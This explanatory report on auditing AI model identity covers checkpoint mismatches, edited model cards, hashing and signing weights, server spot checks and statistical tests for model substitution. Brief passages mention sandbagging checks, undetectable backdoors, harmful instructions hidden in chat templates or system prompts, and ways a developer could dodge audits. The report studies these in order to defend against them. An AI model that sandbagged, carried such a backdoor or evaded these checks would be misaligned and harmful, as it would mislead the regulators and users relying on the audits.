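OpenAI's reasoning model o3 kept the same short name while its weights, training data and computing budget all changed. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, tested a preview in December 2024. According to its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

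OpenAI released o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the same type of test at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize labelled both the 75.7% and 41% results "low", but the shared label does not make them comparable, because in December it meant a run within ARC Prize's spending limit and in April it meant a setting of the product.

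OpenAI confirmed several differences between the preview and the released o3. The released version was a different model, accepted images as well as text, and had less computing available for each answer. OpenAI had also fine-tuned it for chat and other products. The preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas OpenAI did not train the released model directly on the puzzles. Because these changes came together, the two sets of scores can't separate the effect of the different weights from that of the reduced computing.

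The results at high effort are a good reason to record time limits. The released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because too few answers came back. The puzzles that finished first also tended to be easier, so the 82% probably overstates the model's accuracy. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given a score of about 30%, so a developer could quote either number for "o3 at high effort" without making anything up.

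ARC Prize added a notice to its December article on 16 April 2025 to tell readers that the released o3 was not the version it had tested. Any laboratory should be ready to do the same, since a developer may keep citing a result after changing the model.

The version that "o3" refers to could change again after release. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared the new model with o3 and noted that the figures for live models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from those published at launch. OpenAI included a similar note in its GPT-5.6 card. An auditor who finds different safety scores for o3 in two OpenAI documents therefore needs the date of each test before suspecting a mistake.

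### Tests of earlier checkpoints in system cards

Developers often give outside testers a model before its training ends. Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes the version that the UK's AI Safety Institute tested as "near-final". Thorough tests take weeks, so waiting for the final checkpoint would delay the release. Testers can also learn more from a helpful-only version than from the finished model, which may refuse to answer the most important questions.

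An auditor still has to match each result with a checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests on several ordinary snapshots (the company's word for checkpoints), several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. One check for sandbagging, which is deliberately poor performance on a test, combined results from different snapshots. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a pool that included two partly trained snapshots, the final one and a further version, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Pooling is a reasonable way to look for a problem, but an overall rate from such a pool would not show how often the released checkpoint behaved badly, so the auditor should ask for the results by snapshot.

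Results in Anthropic's later model cards come from the final snapshots unless the card specifies otherwise, so an auditor only has to look for the exceptions. Some of the exceptions are important in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Outside evaluators received different iterations of the model, with training against harmful answers, without it, or both. In a test of automated influence campaigns, Anthropic used a helpful-only variant, which scored in the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to influence were simulated. The score also came from a variant other than the two that Anthropic was releasing.

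The September card is also inconsistent about the filters. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, but in the evaluations section it says Mythos 5.1 has no safeguards. Perhaps Anthropic turned all the filters off for its tests and leaves some on for its vetted customers. If so, some results for "Mythos 5.1" describe a configuration that even those customers can't use. The filters field of an identity record would show which filters were on in each case.

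A training figure may also describe a different checkpoint from the one customers use. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) includes a curve of the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and Kaplan stresses that this figure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. It therefore describes a model before it has learned to act as an assistant. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. A regulator that adopted such limits would have to specify when in training the developer measures loss. Otherwise a company near the limit could choose a checkpoint that met it.

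If a laboratory has tested an earlier checkpoint, the auditor can have it repeat some of the tests on the final one. For Heron-2, the laboratory might run 200 of the original questions on both the 3 March and 24 March checkpoints. With scores near 50%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only fairly large changes. It would still be much better than assuming that three weeks of training had made no difference.

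### What a model card proves

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as short documents to accompany trained models. Their template started with the model's developer, date, version and type, followed by its intended uses, the test data and how results varied between groups of people. Cards for the leading models have since become much longer, and the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages.

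An authentic copy of a card proves what the developer had stated by a given date. That proof can be valuable when the card also serves as a California transparency report, since a false statement in it may break the law. The auditor can also compare the card with later filings. If Heron-2's card calls the checkpoint the laboratory tested "near-final" and the developer later tells a regulator that the laboratory tested the released checkpoint, at least one of the statements is wrong. The card can't prove that the tests took place as described, or that the developer released the checkpoint it tested and still runs the same configuration.

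A long card may also omit basic facts. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the June release, lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Brundage and colleagues find that public information about AI systems rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. An auditor can ask for the missing conditions and enter them in the identity record, but needs access to the company's internal test logs to find withheld results.

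Developers sometimes publish a model card after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card in April, so for the first few weeks an auditor would have had no card to compare with the service. California's deadline for transparency reports should prevent such a gap for the models it covers, though a developer could still change the report soon after publishing it.

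### Cards edited after publication

Developers sometimes edit a model card after publishing it, and some edits change which configuration a result describes. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" on 3 June 2026, six days after publishing the card. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The score may have been right from the start, but anyone who tried to reproduce it from the first version would have used the wrong limit.

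Anthropic published the model card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and corrected it on 11 and 25 June. It had mislabelled some figures "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Both names refer to the same weights, so readers could tell only from the label whether the filters were on. Anthropic had also written that Fable 5 did best on a business simulation at "max effort", when the correct setting was "high effort".

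Another correction, on 25 June, changed the summary's rating of misalignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. In September, Anthropic raised its rating for the 5.1 models from "very low" to "low". An auditor with an uncorrected copy of the June summary would see "low" both times and might conclude that the company's view had not changed.

The largest edit followed a change in the service. The original card described safeguards that reduced Fable 5's effectiveness when someone used it to develop leading AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted part of this passage on 10 June. A comment from 9 June in the Hacker News thread *System Card* includes the sentence saying that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". After criticism, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8,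 and the card of 11 June describes this change.

Both versions of the card may have been accurate when Anthropic published them. But for an answer that a user received on 10 June, the auditor needs the old text, and the changelog only summarises the changes. Anthropic also may not have edited the card on the same day it changed the service. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes an announcement in which Anthropic promised the visible fallback "starting this week", with part of the change for programmers due a few days later. The auditor would have to get the exact time from the company's release logs.

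Anthropic deserves some credit for keeping a dated changelog, since a developer can replace a file without telling anyone, and a link will then lead to the new version. The company Bike4Mind keeps its own copy of the June card and, in *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, sends readers who want a fresh one to an official page that redirects to the published file. It adds that the card stayed online after Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, following a US export-control directive. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model is available just because its card is on the company's website.

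### Finding out what a card contained on a given day

Outside archives can supply the missing versions. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, holds two copies of OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 card, from 21 and 27 August 2026, each with a time and a hash. The hashes differ, but OpenAI had made only minor changes, reformatting the header and adding a link to a new article. An auditor who finds a changed hash therefore needs to compare the two texts to see whether the change matters.

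An archived copy from 21 August shows that the text existed by then, but OpenAI might have published it much earlier. If the next copy is different, the page changed at least once between the two dates, and more frequent copies narrow that interval. The times come from the archive's own clock, so an auditor in a serious dispute should look for a second, independent copy. The quotations from the Fable 5 card on 9 and 10 June support each other in this way, although they cover only a small part of its 319 pages.

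Saving the evidence is easier at the start. On the day the developer files its declaration for Heron-2, the auditor should download the model card, record its web address and the time, calculate the file's hash, and give a copy to someone neither side controls. The filing should cite that hash and attach the identity records for the tested and served configurations. If the developer later replaces the card, the auditor can compare the new text with the old and ask which entries in those records have changed.

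## Fixing a model's identity with hashes and signatures

Hashing a saved model card fixes what the developer had stated by a certain day, and the same method works on the model itself. If the developer hashes Heron-2's files when it declares the model and stores the hash outside the company, an auditor can check a year later whether a given set of files matches the declared one. But a model consists of many files, so a hash on a form is of little use unless the auditor knows which files it covers.

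### From many files to one hash

The developer starts by listing every file that affects the model's answers. The weights usually fill several large files. The list also includes a configuration file that describes the architecture, a tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and a chat template that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages in the format the model learned in training. If the developer omits a file, anyone can change it without altering a hash.

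The developer then hashes each file with a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends listing each file with its hash in a manifest and signing the whole manifest. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine weights with a genuine tokenizer from another version. The manifest also needs a fixed order and layout, because the same entries in a different order would produce a different hash. Hashing the manifest gives a single top hash, which can represent the whole model in a filing.

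For large models, developers can arrange the hashes in a tree by hashing the file hashes in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, until only one hash is left. A toy hash function could start with 7 and, for each number in a file, multiply the running total by 31, add the number and keep the last three digits. For a file containing 3, 7 and 1, the total goes from 7 to 220, then 827 (from 6,827), then 638 (from 25,638), so the file's hash is 638. The table gives the hashes for a model with four such files, before and after someone changes the first weight from 3 to 4.

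| Item | Numbers going in | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, file 1 | 3, 7, 1 (later 4, 7, 1) | 638 | 599 |
| Weights, file 2 | 5, 4, 9 | 475 | 475 |
| Tokenizer | 2, 8, 5 | 712 | 712 |
| Chat template | 6, 0, 1 | 304 | 304 |
| Both weights files | Their two hashes | 980 | 771 |
| Tokenizer and template | Their two hashes | 103 | 103 |
| Top hash | The two hashes above | 210 | 731 |

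The top hash changes from 210 to 731. An auditor who has the whole tree can also see that the change is in the first weights file, because the other three file hashes are the same. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which describes a system for checking models as they load, points out that a developer who updates one block only has to recalculate the hashes on the path from that block to the top.

The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so a forger could quickly find other files with a top hash of 210. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

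### Signing, dating and lodging the manifest

A hash does not show who calculated it, so the developer signs the manifest. CoSAI prefers to keep the signature in a separate file, which works with any model format and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

A thief who steals the developer's signing key could sign any model in the developer's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk with certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training system obtains a certificate linked to the account of the person or program doing the signing. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log where edits can be detected. The developer publishes proof of the log entry with the model, so people can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. The developer can also check the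 log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

The date should also come from outside the company, since a developer can set its own computer's clock to any date. It could come from the public log, a timestamping service that signs the hash together with the time of receipt, or a regulator's receipt. Each shows that the manifest existed by the recorded time, though the developer may have created it earlier.

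CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also advises them to sign again at publication. Heron-2's developer would sign the checkpoint of 3 March before sending it to the laboratory and the checkpoint of 24 March before release. Anyone comparing the two top hashes would see that the laboratory had tested a different checkpoint from the one released.

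Filing a hash of a model's 70 billion weights reveals almost nothing about them, but a hash of a short text can reveal what the text says. An outsider who suspects what a system prompt contains could hash likely versions until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and sharing that number only with the auditor.

### Tools, adoption and cost

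The main standard for signing models is the Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains the list of hashes, a signature over the whole list, and room for extra details such as a model's version or training data. Signers can use Sigstore's short-lived certificates, ordinary keys or company certificates.

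According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, including Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that they have the files NVIDIA published. To check whether Meta released the same files, an auditor would need a hash from Meta. Google has also experimented with signing models automatically when people upload them to its Kaggle site. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle signed each model under the uploader's account and recorded every signing in Sigstore's log.

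The practice of checking model signatures has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, finds that companies that download signed models to their servers still have to set up the checks by hand. Users of a closed model such as Heron-2 never receive its files, so a signature on those files helps only if an auditor or inspector can access them.

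Hashing a model adds little time if it is done during the download, so time is a poor reason to skip it. Kliukovkin timed the download of 140 gigabytes, the size of Heron-2 at 16 bits per weight, on a single rented machine. The download took about 37 minutes, and hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature, but that time does not depend on the model's size.

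Frequent checks take more computing time. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their own system hashes the model on the graphics chips that run it, and was up to 269 times faster. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, add that every fine-tuned or converted version needs a new hash and signature, which is a lot of work for a developer with thousands of variants.

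### Bills of materials and signed claims

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. Companies use it, for example, to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems, which supplement those for ordinary software. SecurityWeek reports that the minimum contents for AI include a hash, the name of the function that produced it, and details of datasets and infrastructure. The agencies stressed that the list is not mandatory.

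In July, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which updated what an SBOM for software in general should contain. According to ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner, the additions include component hashes and the author's signature. A regulator that wanted hashes in AI filings could therefore refer to an existing format, though it would have to make the entries compulsory.

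A developer can also attach other statements to a model's hash. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose signed claims about a model's training (the datasets, code, software, settings, type of chip, and start and end times) and its release (the name, version, file format, security scans and evaluation results), with each claim citing the model's hash. An automated check in the company's software then admits, quarantines or blocks the model based on this evidence. This is a position paper, and they have not yet measured how much the scheme would slow a company down.

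Suppose the laboratory signs the statement "we found no dangerous capabilities in the model with top hash 210". If the developer reuses it for the model with top hash 731, anyone who checks the hashes will notice. A signed statement could tie a compute figure to a model in the same way, but Tan and colleagues do not include the total number of operations or the number of chips in their list. A developer would have to add them to support a filing under the AI Act.

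### Different hash, nearly the same behaviour

A changed hash means that some bytes have changed, but the model's answers may still be the same. If Heron-2's developer splits the same weights into 60 files instead of 30, every file hash changes even though the model is the same. The developer can avoid this by hashing each tensor (a named block of weights) instead of each file.

Converting a model to fewer bits is harder to deal with because it does change the numbers. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, converted a small public model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to about 4 bits per weight on two computers with different types of processor. They used the same program and the same original weights, but the resulting files differed because of a setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. When both computers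 rounded twice, the files were identical. Changing the setting on one computer altered 0.22% of the weights. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10.744 with one setting and 10.750 with the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

An auditor could therefore repeat the conversion and compare hashes if the developer had recorded how it was done. Such records are rare. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of converted models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and none recorded everything needed to rebuild its files exactly. They then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections that were unusually open about their inputs. They could recreate only one from the published information alone. After adding the rounding setting and the exact number format of each block, they recreated seven on an ordinary x86 computer.

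Some conversions also use a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on a sample of text. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same sample and got slightly different values. Using their version changed 141 of the converted model's 335 blocks. The developer therefore has to keep the original calibration file and include its hash in the manifest.

It is risky for an auditor to accept a file just because its weights are close to the expected ones. Liu and Tsai made tiny changes to the weights for a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All three of their statistical tests missed the changes, because each change was small enough to pass for a rounding difference. If an auditor can't rebuild a converted version exactly, it is safer to treat that version as a separate model with its own hash and tests.

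### Same hash, different behaviour

The opposite mismatch is more likely to mislead a regulator because the hash does not reveal it. A developer can change the system prompt, filters or routing without changing the weights' hash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, would have the same weights hash despite their different filters. Liu and Tsai also cite research in which attackers hid harmful instructions in a chat template, a small file supplied with the weights, without changing the weights themselves.

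For conversions, Liu and Tsai want the manifest to cover the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the software environment, and the tokenizer and template. A declaration about a served system has to cover the parts around the model as well:

| Part | What the developer should hash or record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every block of weights, with its number format |
| Conversion | Hash of the original weights, format chosen for each block, calibration file, program version and build settings |
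| Text handling | Tokenizer and chat template |
| Instructions | System prompt and descriptions of the tools |
| Filters | Weights of any filter model, its sensitivity, and what happens when it triggers |
| Routing | The rules, and the top hash of every model that may answer |
| Serving | Serving software, reasoning effort, length limits and other defaults |

Developers can help auditors by calculating one top hash for the weights and another for the whole configuration. When the developer edits the system prompt, the configuration hash changes and the weights hash stays the same, so the auditor knows nobody has retrained the model. If the prompt includes the date or the user's name, the developer can hash a version with blanks in their place.

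A hash can't fix everything that affects an answer. Web search results change by the hour, and a filter that another company operates can change without the developer knowing. The manifest can only list these services and the dates on which Heron-2 used them.

### Who keeps the weights

Nobody can recover a model's weights from their hash, but anyone who later receives the weights can check them against it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, relies on this property. An inspector who holds a hash can demand the original weights, and the developer can't substitute others because their hash would not match.

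However, someone has to keep a copy of the weights. If the developer deletes the checkpoint of 24 March, the regulator still has the hash but nothing to compare it with. The simplest arrangement is to require the developer to keep the weights for a fixed number of years and penalise it for losing them. This creates no new copy for a thief to steal, but a developer with something to hide may delete the weights and accept the penalty.

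The alternative is escrow, where an independent party keeps a copy of the model. The developer can encrypt the copy and give the key to someone else, so that neither the keeper nor the key-holder can run the model alone. The keeper should hash the files before the developer encrypts them, or watch a trusted party do so, because the keeper can't check what an encrypted file contains. Escrow seems worthwhile mainly for models whose identity might matter in a serious investigation, because a leak could let people misuse a dangerous model.

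Whoever checks the hash also needs access to the weights on the servers. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, assigns the check to the cloud company. The trust would send the company a hash of the approved weights, and the company would compare it with a hash of the weights the developer deploys. This doesn't work if the developer owns its servers.

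Chips might eventually help there. Scher and Thiergart discuss having individual chips occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory, ideally signed by the chip. They rate the feasibility as medium and give a timescale of one to five years. A large model is spread over several chips, so each record would cover only part of it, and the auditor would need matching hashes for those parts. Programs also differ in where they store weights in a chip's memory, so the chip would need the weights' location.

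### Inspecting servers at random

An auditor can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. Suppose 5% of Heron-2's servers run a build other than the declared one. The chance that 59 random choices all land on servers running the declared build is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so 59 checks would find at least one of the other servers with a probability of just over 95%.

The number of checks depends mainly on the share of altered servers and hardly at all on the size of a large fleet. If 1% of the servers run another build, the auditor needs 299 checks for the same probability. Liu and Tsai give the exact formula for spot checks on parts of a file, and it applies equally to servers. If *m* of *N* servers are altered and the auditor checks *k* different ones, the probability of finding at least one is

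1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 50 altered servers out of 1,000, 59 checks succeed about 95.6% of the time. With a single altered server out of 1,000, the auditor would need 950 checks to reach 95%. Sampling is a good way to catch a developer that saves money by running a cheaper model on many machines, and a poor way to find one machine set aside for a special customer.

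If all 59 sampled servers match, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the servers are altered, but can't conclude that none are. If 2% were altered, 59 checks would miss all of them about 30% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor chooses from a complete list of servers and that the developer has no time to prepare. With a day's notice, the developer could load the declared weights onto the chosen machines. For the same reason, the *Chinchilla* proposal requires chips to save their weights at random times. How traffic is divided among servers also matters, because a developer could send all its free users to 3% of them. An auditor who cares about what those users get should pick requests at random and inspect the servers that handled them.

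Physical inspection would be slow. The same proposal suggests that one inspector might verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if the chips were brought to a central location. At eight chips per server, 59 servers contain 472 chips, which would take one inspector nearly half a year at that rate. Regular checks would probably need software that reads and hashes the weights automatically, and the auditor would have to be sure that the developer could not tamper with that software.

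### A matching hash and a false declaration

Matching hashes prove that two sets of files are the same, but not that what the developer first declared about them was true. If Heron-2's training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could still sign a manifest that gives 8.4 × 10²⁴, and every later check of the weights would succeed. Tan and colleagues also note that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that someone trained into the model to appear only on a certain trigger. If the backdoor was there when the developer calculated the hash, the files will still match it.

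CoSAI accepts this limit and treats a signature as a way to attach a claim to the person who makes it. If the claim is false, people can stop trusting that person. A regulator can also use the signed statement as evidence.

For some claims, the auditor can avoid relying on the developer's signature. The laboratory that tests Heron-2 should hash the files it receives and put the hash in its own signed report. A laboratory that tests the model only through the developer's service can't do this, because it never receives the files.

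Kliukovkin points out that an attacker could replace a model with an earlier version that the same developer signed, and the signature would still be valid. The check therefore has to specify the expected model and version. In Kliukovkin's design, the server checks the files only when it starts, so someone with access could change them afterwards.

Even if the weights on a server's disk currently match the declared hash, this does not show that those weights produced a particular answer. In a draft standard for signing models from training to output, Sharif notes that Sigstore covers stored files but not a model's outputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes checking the hash of the weights cryptographically each time the model answers.

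## Testing from outside whether a model is the declared one

An auditor who can't inspect the servers can still send requests to the service and study the answers. Two copies of Heron-2 will often answer the same question differently, because language models generate text partly at random. The auditor therefore has to compare how often various answers appear, and collect enough answers to tell a real difference from chance.

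### How many answers a test needs

Suppose Heron-2 answers "A" to a question 60% of the time, and a cheaper model that the provider might use instead answers "A" 30% of the time. In 16 answers, Heron-2 gives about ten As on average and the cheaper model about five. If the auditor flags any service that gives six or fewer As, a service running Heron-2 has about a 6% chance of being flagged by mistake, and one running the cheaper model has about an 82% chance of being caught, which is called the test's power.

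For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, a standard approximation for the number of answers is

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*p* − *q*)]²,

where *p* is the declared model's share of As and *q* is the share that the service gives. With 0.6 and 0.3, the result is 15.8, or about 16.

A provider may also use the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for a random fifth of requests, the service answers "A" 54% of the time (four fifths of 60% plus one fifth of 30%), and the auditor needs about 420 answers. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 6, and detecting a gap one fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many answers.

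Both figures assume that the auditor knows the 60% exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from a reference model (a trusted copy of Heron-2), the test takes about 33 answers each from the reference model and the audited model to detect full substitution, and about 840 each to detect substitution of one in five answers.

### Comparing the service with a trusted copy

Real tests use many questions and longer answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, which compares answers from the service with answers from a reference model to judge whether the same source could have produced both. In its main experiment, the service and the reference model each had to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per snippet.

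Their test scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they agree. It then compares the average similarity within each set of answers with the average similarity between the sets. The result is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = (similarity within the reference set) + (similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets).

For the one-letter question above, two answers from Heron-2 match with a probability of 0.52, two from the cheaper model with 0.58, and one from each with 0.46. The discrepancy is 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. If the provider uses the cheaper model for only one answer in five, the discrepancy falls to 0.0072. The auditor can estimate how large a discrepancy chance alone could produce by shuffling all the answers into two random groups, recalculating the discrepancy, and repeating this about a thousand times.

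In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models whose weights had been rounded to fewer bits or whose text carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but detected a swap between two Llama models only about three quarters of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies. Meta had published the weights, so they could run the reference themselves. They ran it at two commonly accepted levels of precision and flagged a service only if it differed from both. Eleven services failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

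A failed test shows that the service's answers differ from the reference's, but does not identify the cause. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. A gap that large could mean a different model, but heavy rounding or a wrong setting could also produce it. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers.

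The two-sample test sends the service the same question several times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the service each question only once, and sends the same question 100 times to a local copy of the declared model. The local copy then scores all 101 answers by how far down its own list of likely next words each word stood, and the answers are ranked by score. If the service runs the declared model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 questions, the ranks of the service's answers should spread out evenly, and a cluster at one end suggests a different model produced them.

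This test detected hidden system prompts with instructions to drop a model's safety rules, and often detected models rounded to 4 bits per weight. It did no better than chance on 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, flagging them about 5% of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate. It flagged Llama-3.2-3B as served by the companies Nebius and Novita in 96% and 99% of trials, respectively. The auditor needs the model's weights, so the test suits open models, or closed ones whose developer hands over the weights.

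### Fingerprints that need no weights

For two methods published in 2026, the auditor needs only a service known to run the declared model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. Most models answer easy questions alike, and a model's guesses on very obscure ones vary between attempts. For some questions in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one that other models don't share. Heron-2 might repeatedly answer, for instance, that a small bridge opened in 1931 when it opened in 1934.

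The auditor stores a few hundred such answers, then puts the same questions to the reference model again and counts how often the new answers contradict the stored ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened on 1.3% of its 224 questions. To allow for chance and for the uncertainty in that figure, the test would accept a service whose answers contradicted the stored ones on up to about 7% of the questions.

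Fang and colleagues tried the method on 16 models. It caught all 155 of the substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no alarm in 16 honest trials. Sixteen trials can't establish a low false-alarm rate, because a test with a true rate of 17% would still raise no alarm in about one of every twenty such sets of trials. A later round added 28 honest trials, again without an alarm, and over all 44 trials the same calculation gives a rate of about 7%. Partial substitution was harder to catch. In simulations with eight pairs of models, the provider had to replace between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair, before the test caught it 95% of the time. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried, cost about 67 cents once they had prepared the questions.

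Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, uses even simpler questions, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models don't answer these randomly, and each has its own bias. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages and compared the distributions of their answers.

With 240 one-word answers, the test wrongly rejected about 9.5% of honest claims and accepted about 9.5% of false ones. With all 40 combinations of task and language, both rates fell to 7.3%. The test is accurate enough to choose services for a closer look, but not to accuse anyone. If 50 of 1,000 services cheat, a test with 7.3% errors would catch about 46 of them and also flag about 69 honest ones. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before answering, including some of the most capable.

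### Honest differences in serving

Companies that run the same weights may get different answers because they set a different temperature (how random the model's output is), discourage repeated words, add a system prompt, or use different serving software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found large discrepancies between copies of the same model, even when one came from a reputable provider, and concluded that nobody should fully trust an outside test of a model's identity.

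Small formatting differences can also affect the result. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on Hugging Face's service, the two-sample test flagged it every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

An auditor can allow for differences between honest services by widening the range of results that count as the same model, but this makes substitution harder to detect. Suppose honest services running Heron-2 answer "A" between 55% and 60% of the time, so the auditor has to accept a rate as low as 55%. Full substitution, which gives 30%, can still be detected with about 23 answers. Substituting one answer in five gives 54% if the provider's settings would otherwise have produced 60%, and telling 54% from 55% takes about 15,300 answers. If honest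 services could go as low as 54%, no number of answers would reveal this partial substitution.

Fang and colleagues compared several tests while varying the system prompt, the temperature and the use of retrieved documents but keeping the model the same. The two-sample test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 honest trials, and their own test raised none. Those 29 count as false alarms only if the declaration covers just the weights, not the whole configuration.

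Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, build the honest differences into the test. They run the declared model locally and measure how surprising it finds each answer that the service returns. For an answer made up of several tokens, the score is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²),

where *s* is the surprise at each token (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H* is the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and *σ*² is the variance of that surprise. Honest changes of settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute adds a few answers with very high scores. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks normal, and then counts the answers that still score above 3.

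To decide how many such answers to tolerate, Mei and colleagues generated honest answers under 16 to 19 configurations and used the most tolerant threshold that any configuration required. When they left out settings that discourage repetition, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits. With those settings included, the highest false-alarm rate among 26 honest services was 6.9%.

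When a provider replaced one answer in ten, the test with 200 requests detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. With long answers from one platform, it almost never detected Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. This is a serious gap for a regulator because an older version is one of the more likely models for a service to run by mistake.

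Under the same tolerant thresholds, the two-sample and rank-based tests caught none of the cases in the main comparison where one answer in ten was substituted. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests to their own set-up, and Fang and colleagues also ran the competing tests themselves, so these comparisons probably make the newer methods look better than they are. The figures in the table come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the tests.

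| Test | What the auditor needs | Size of an audit | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
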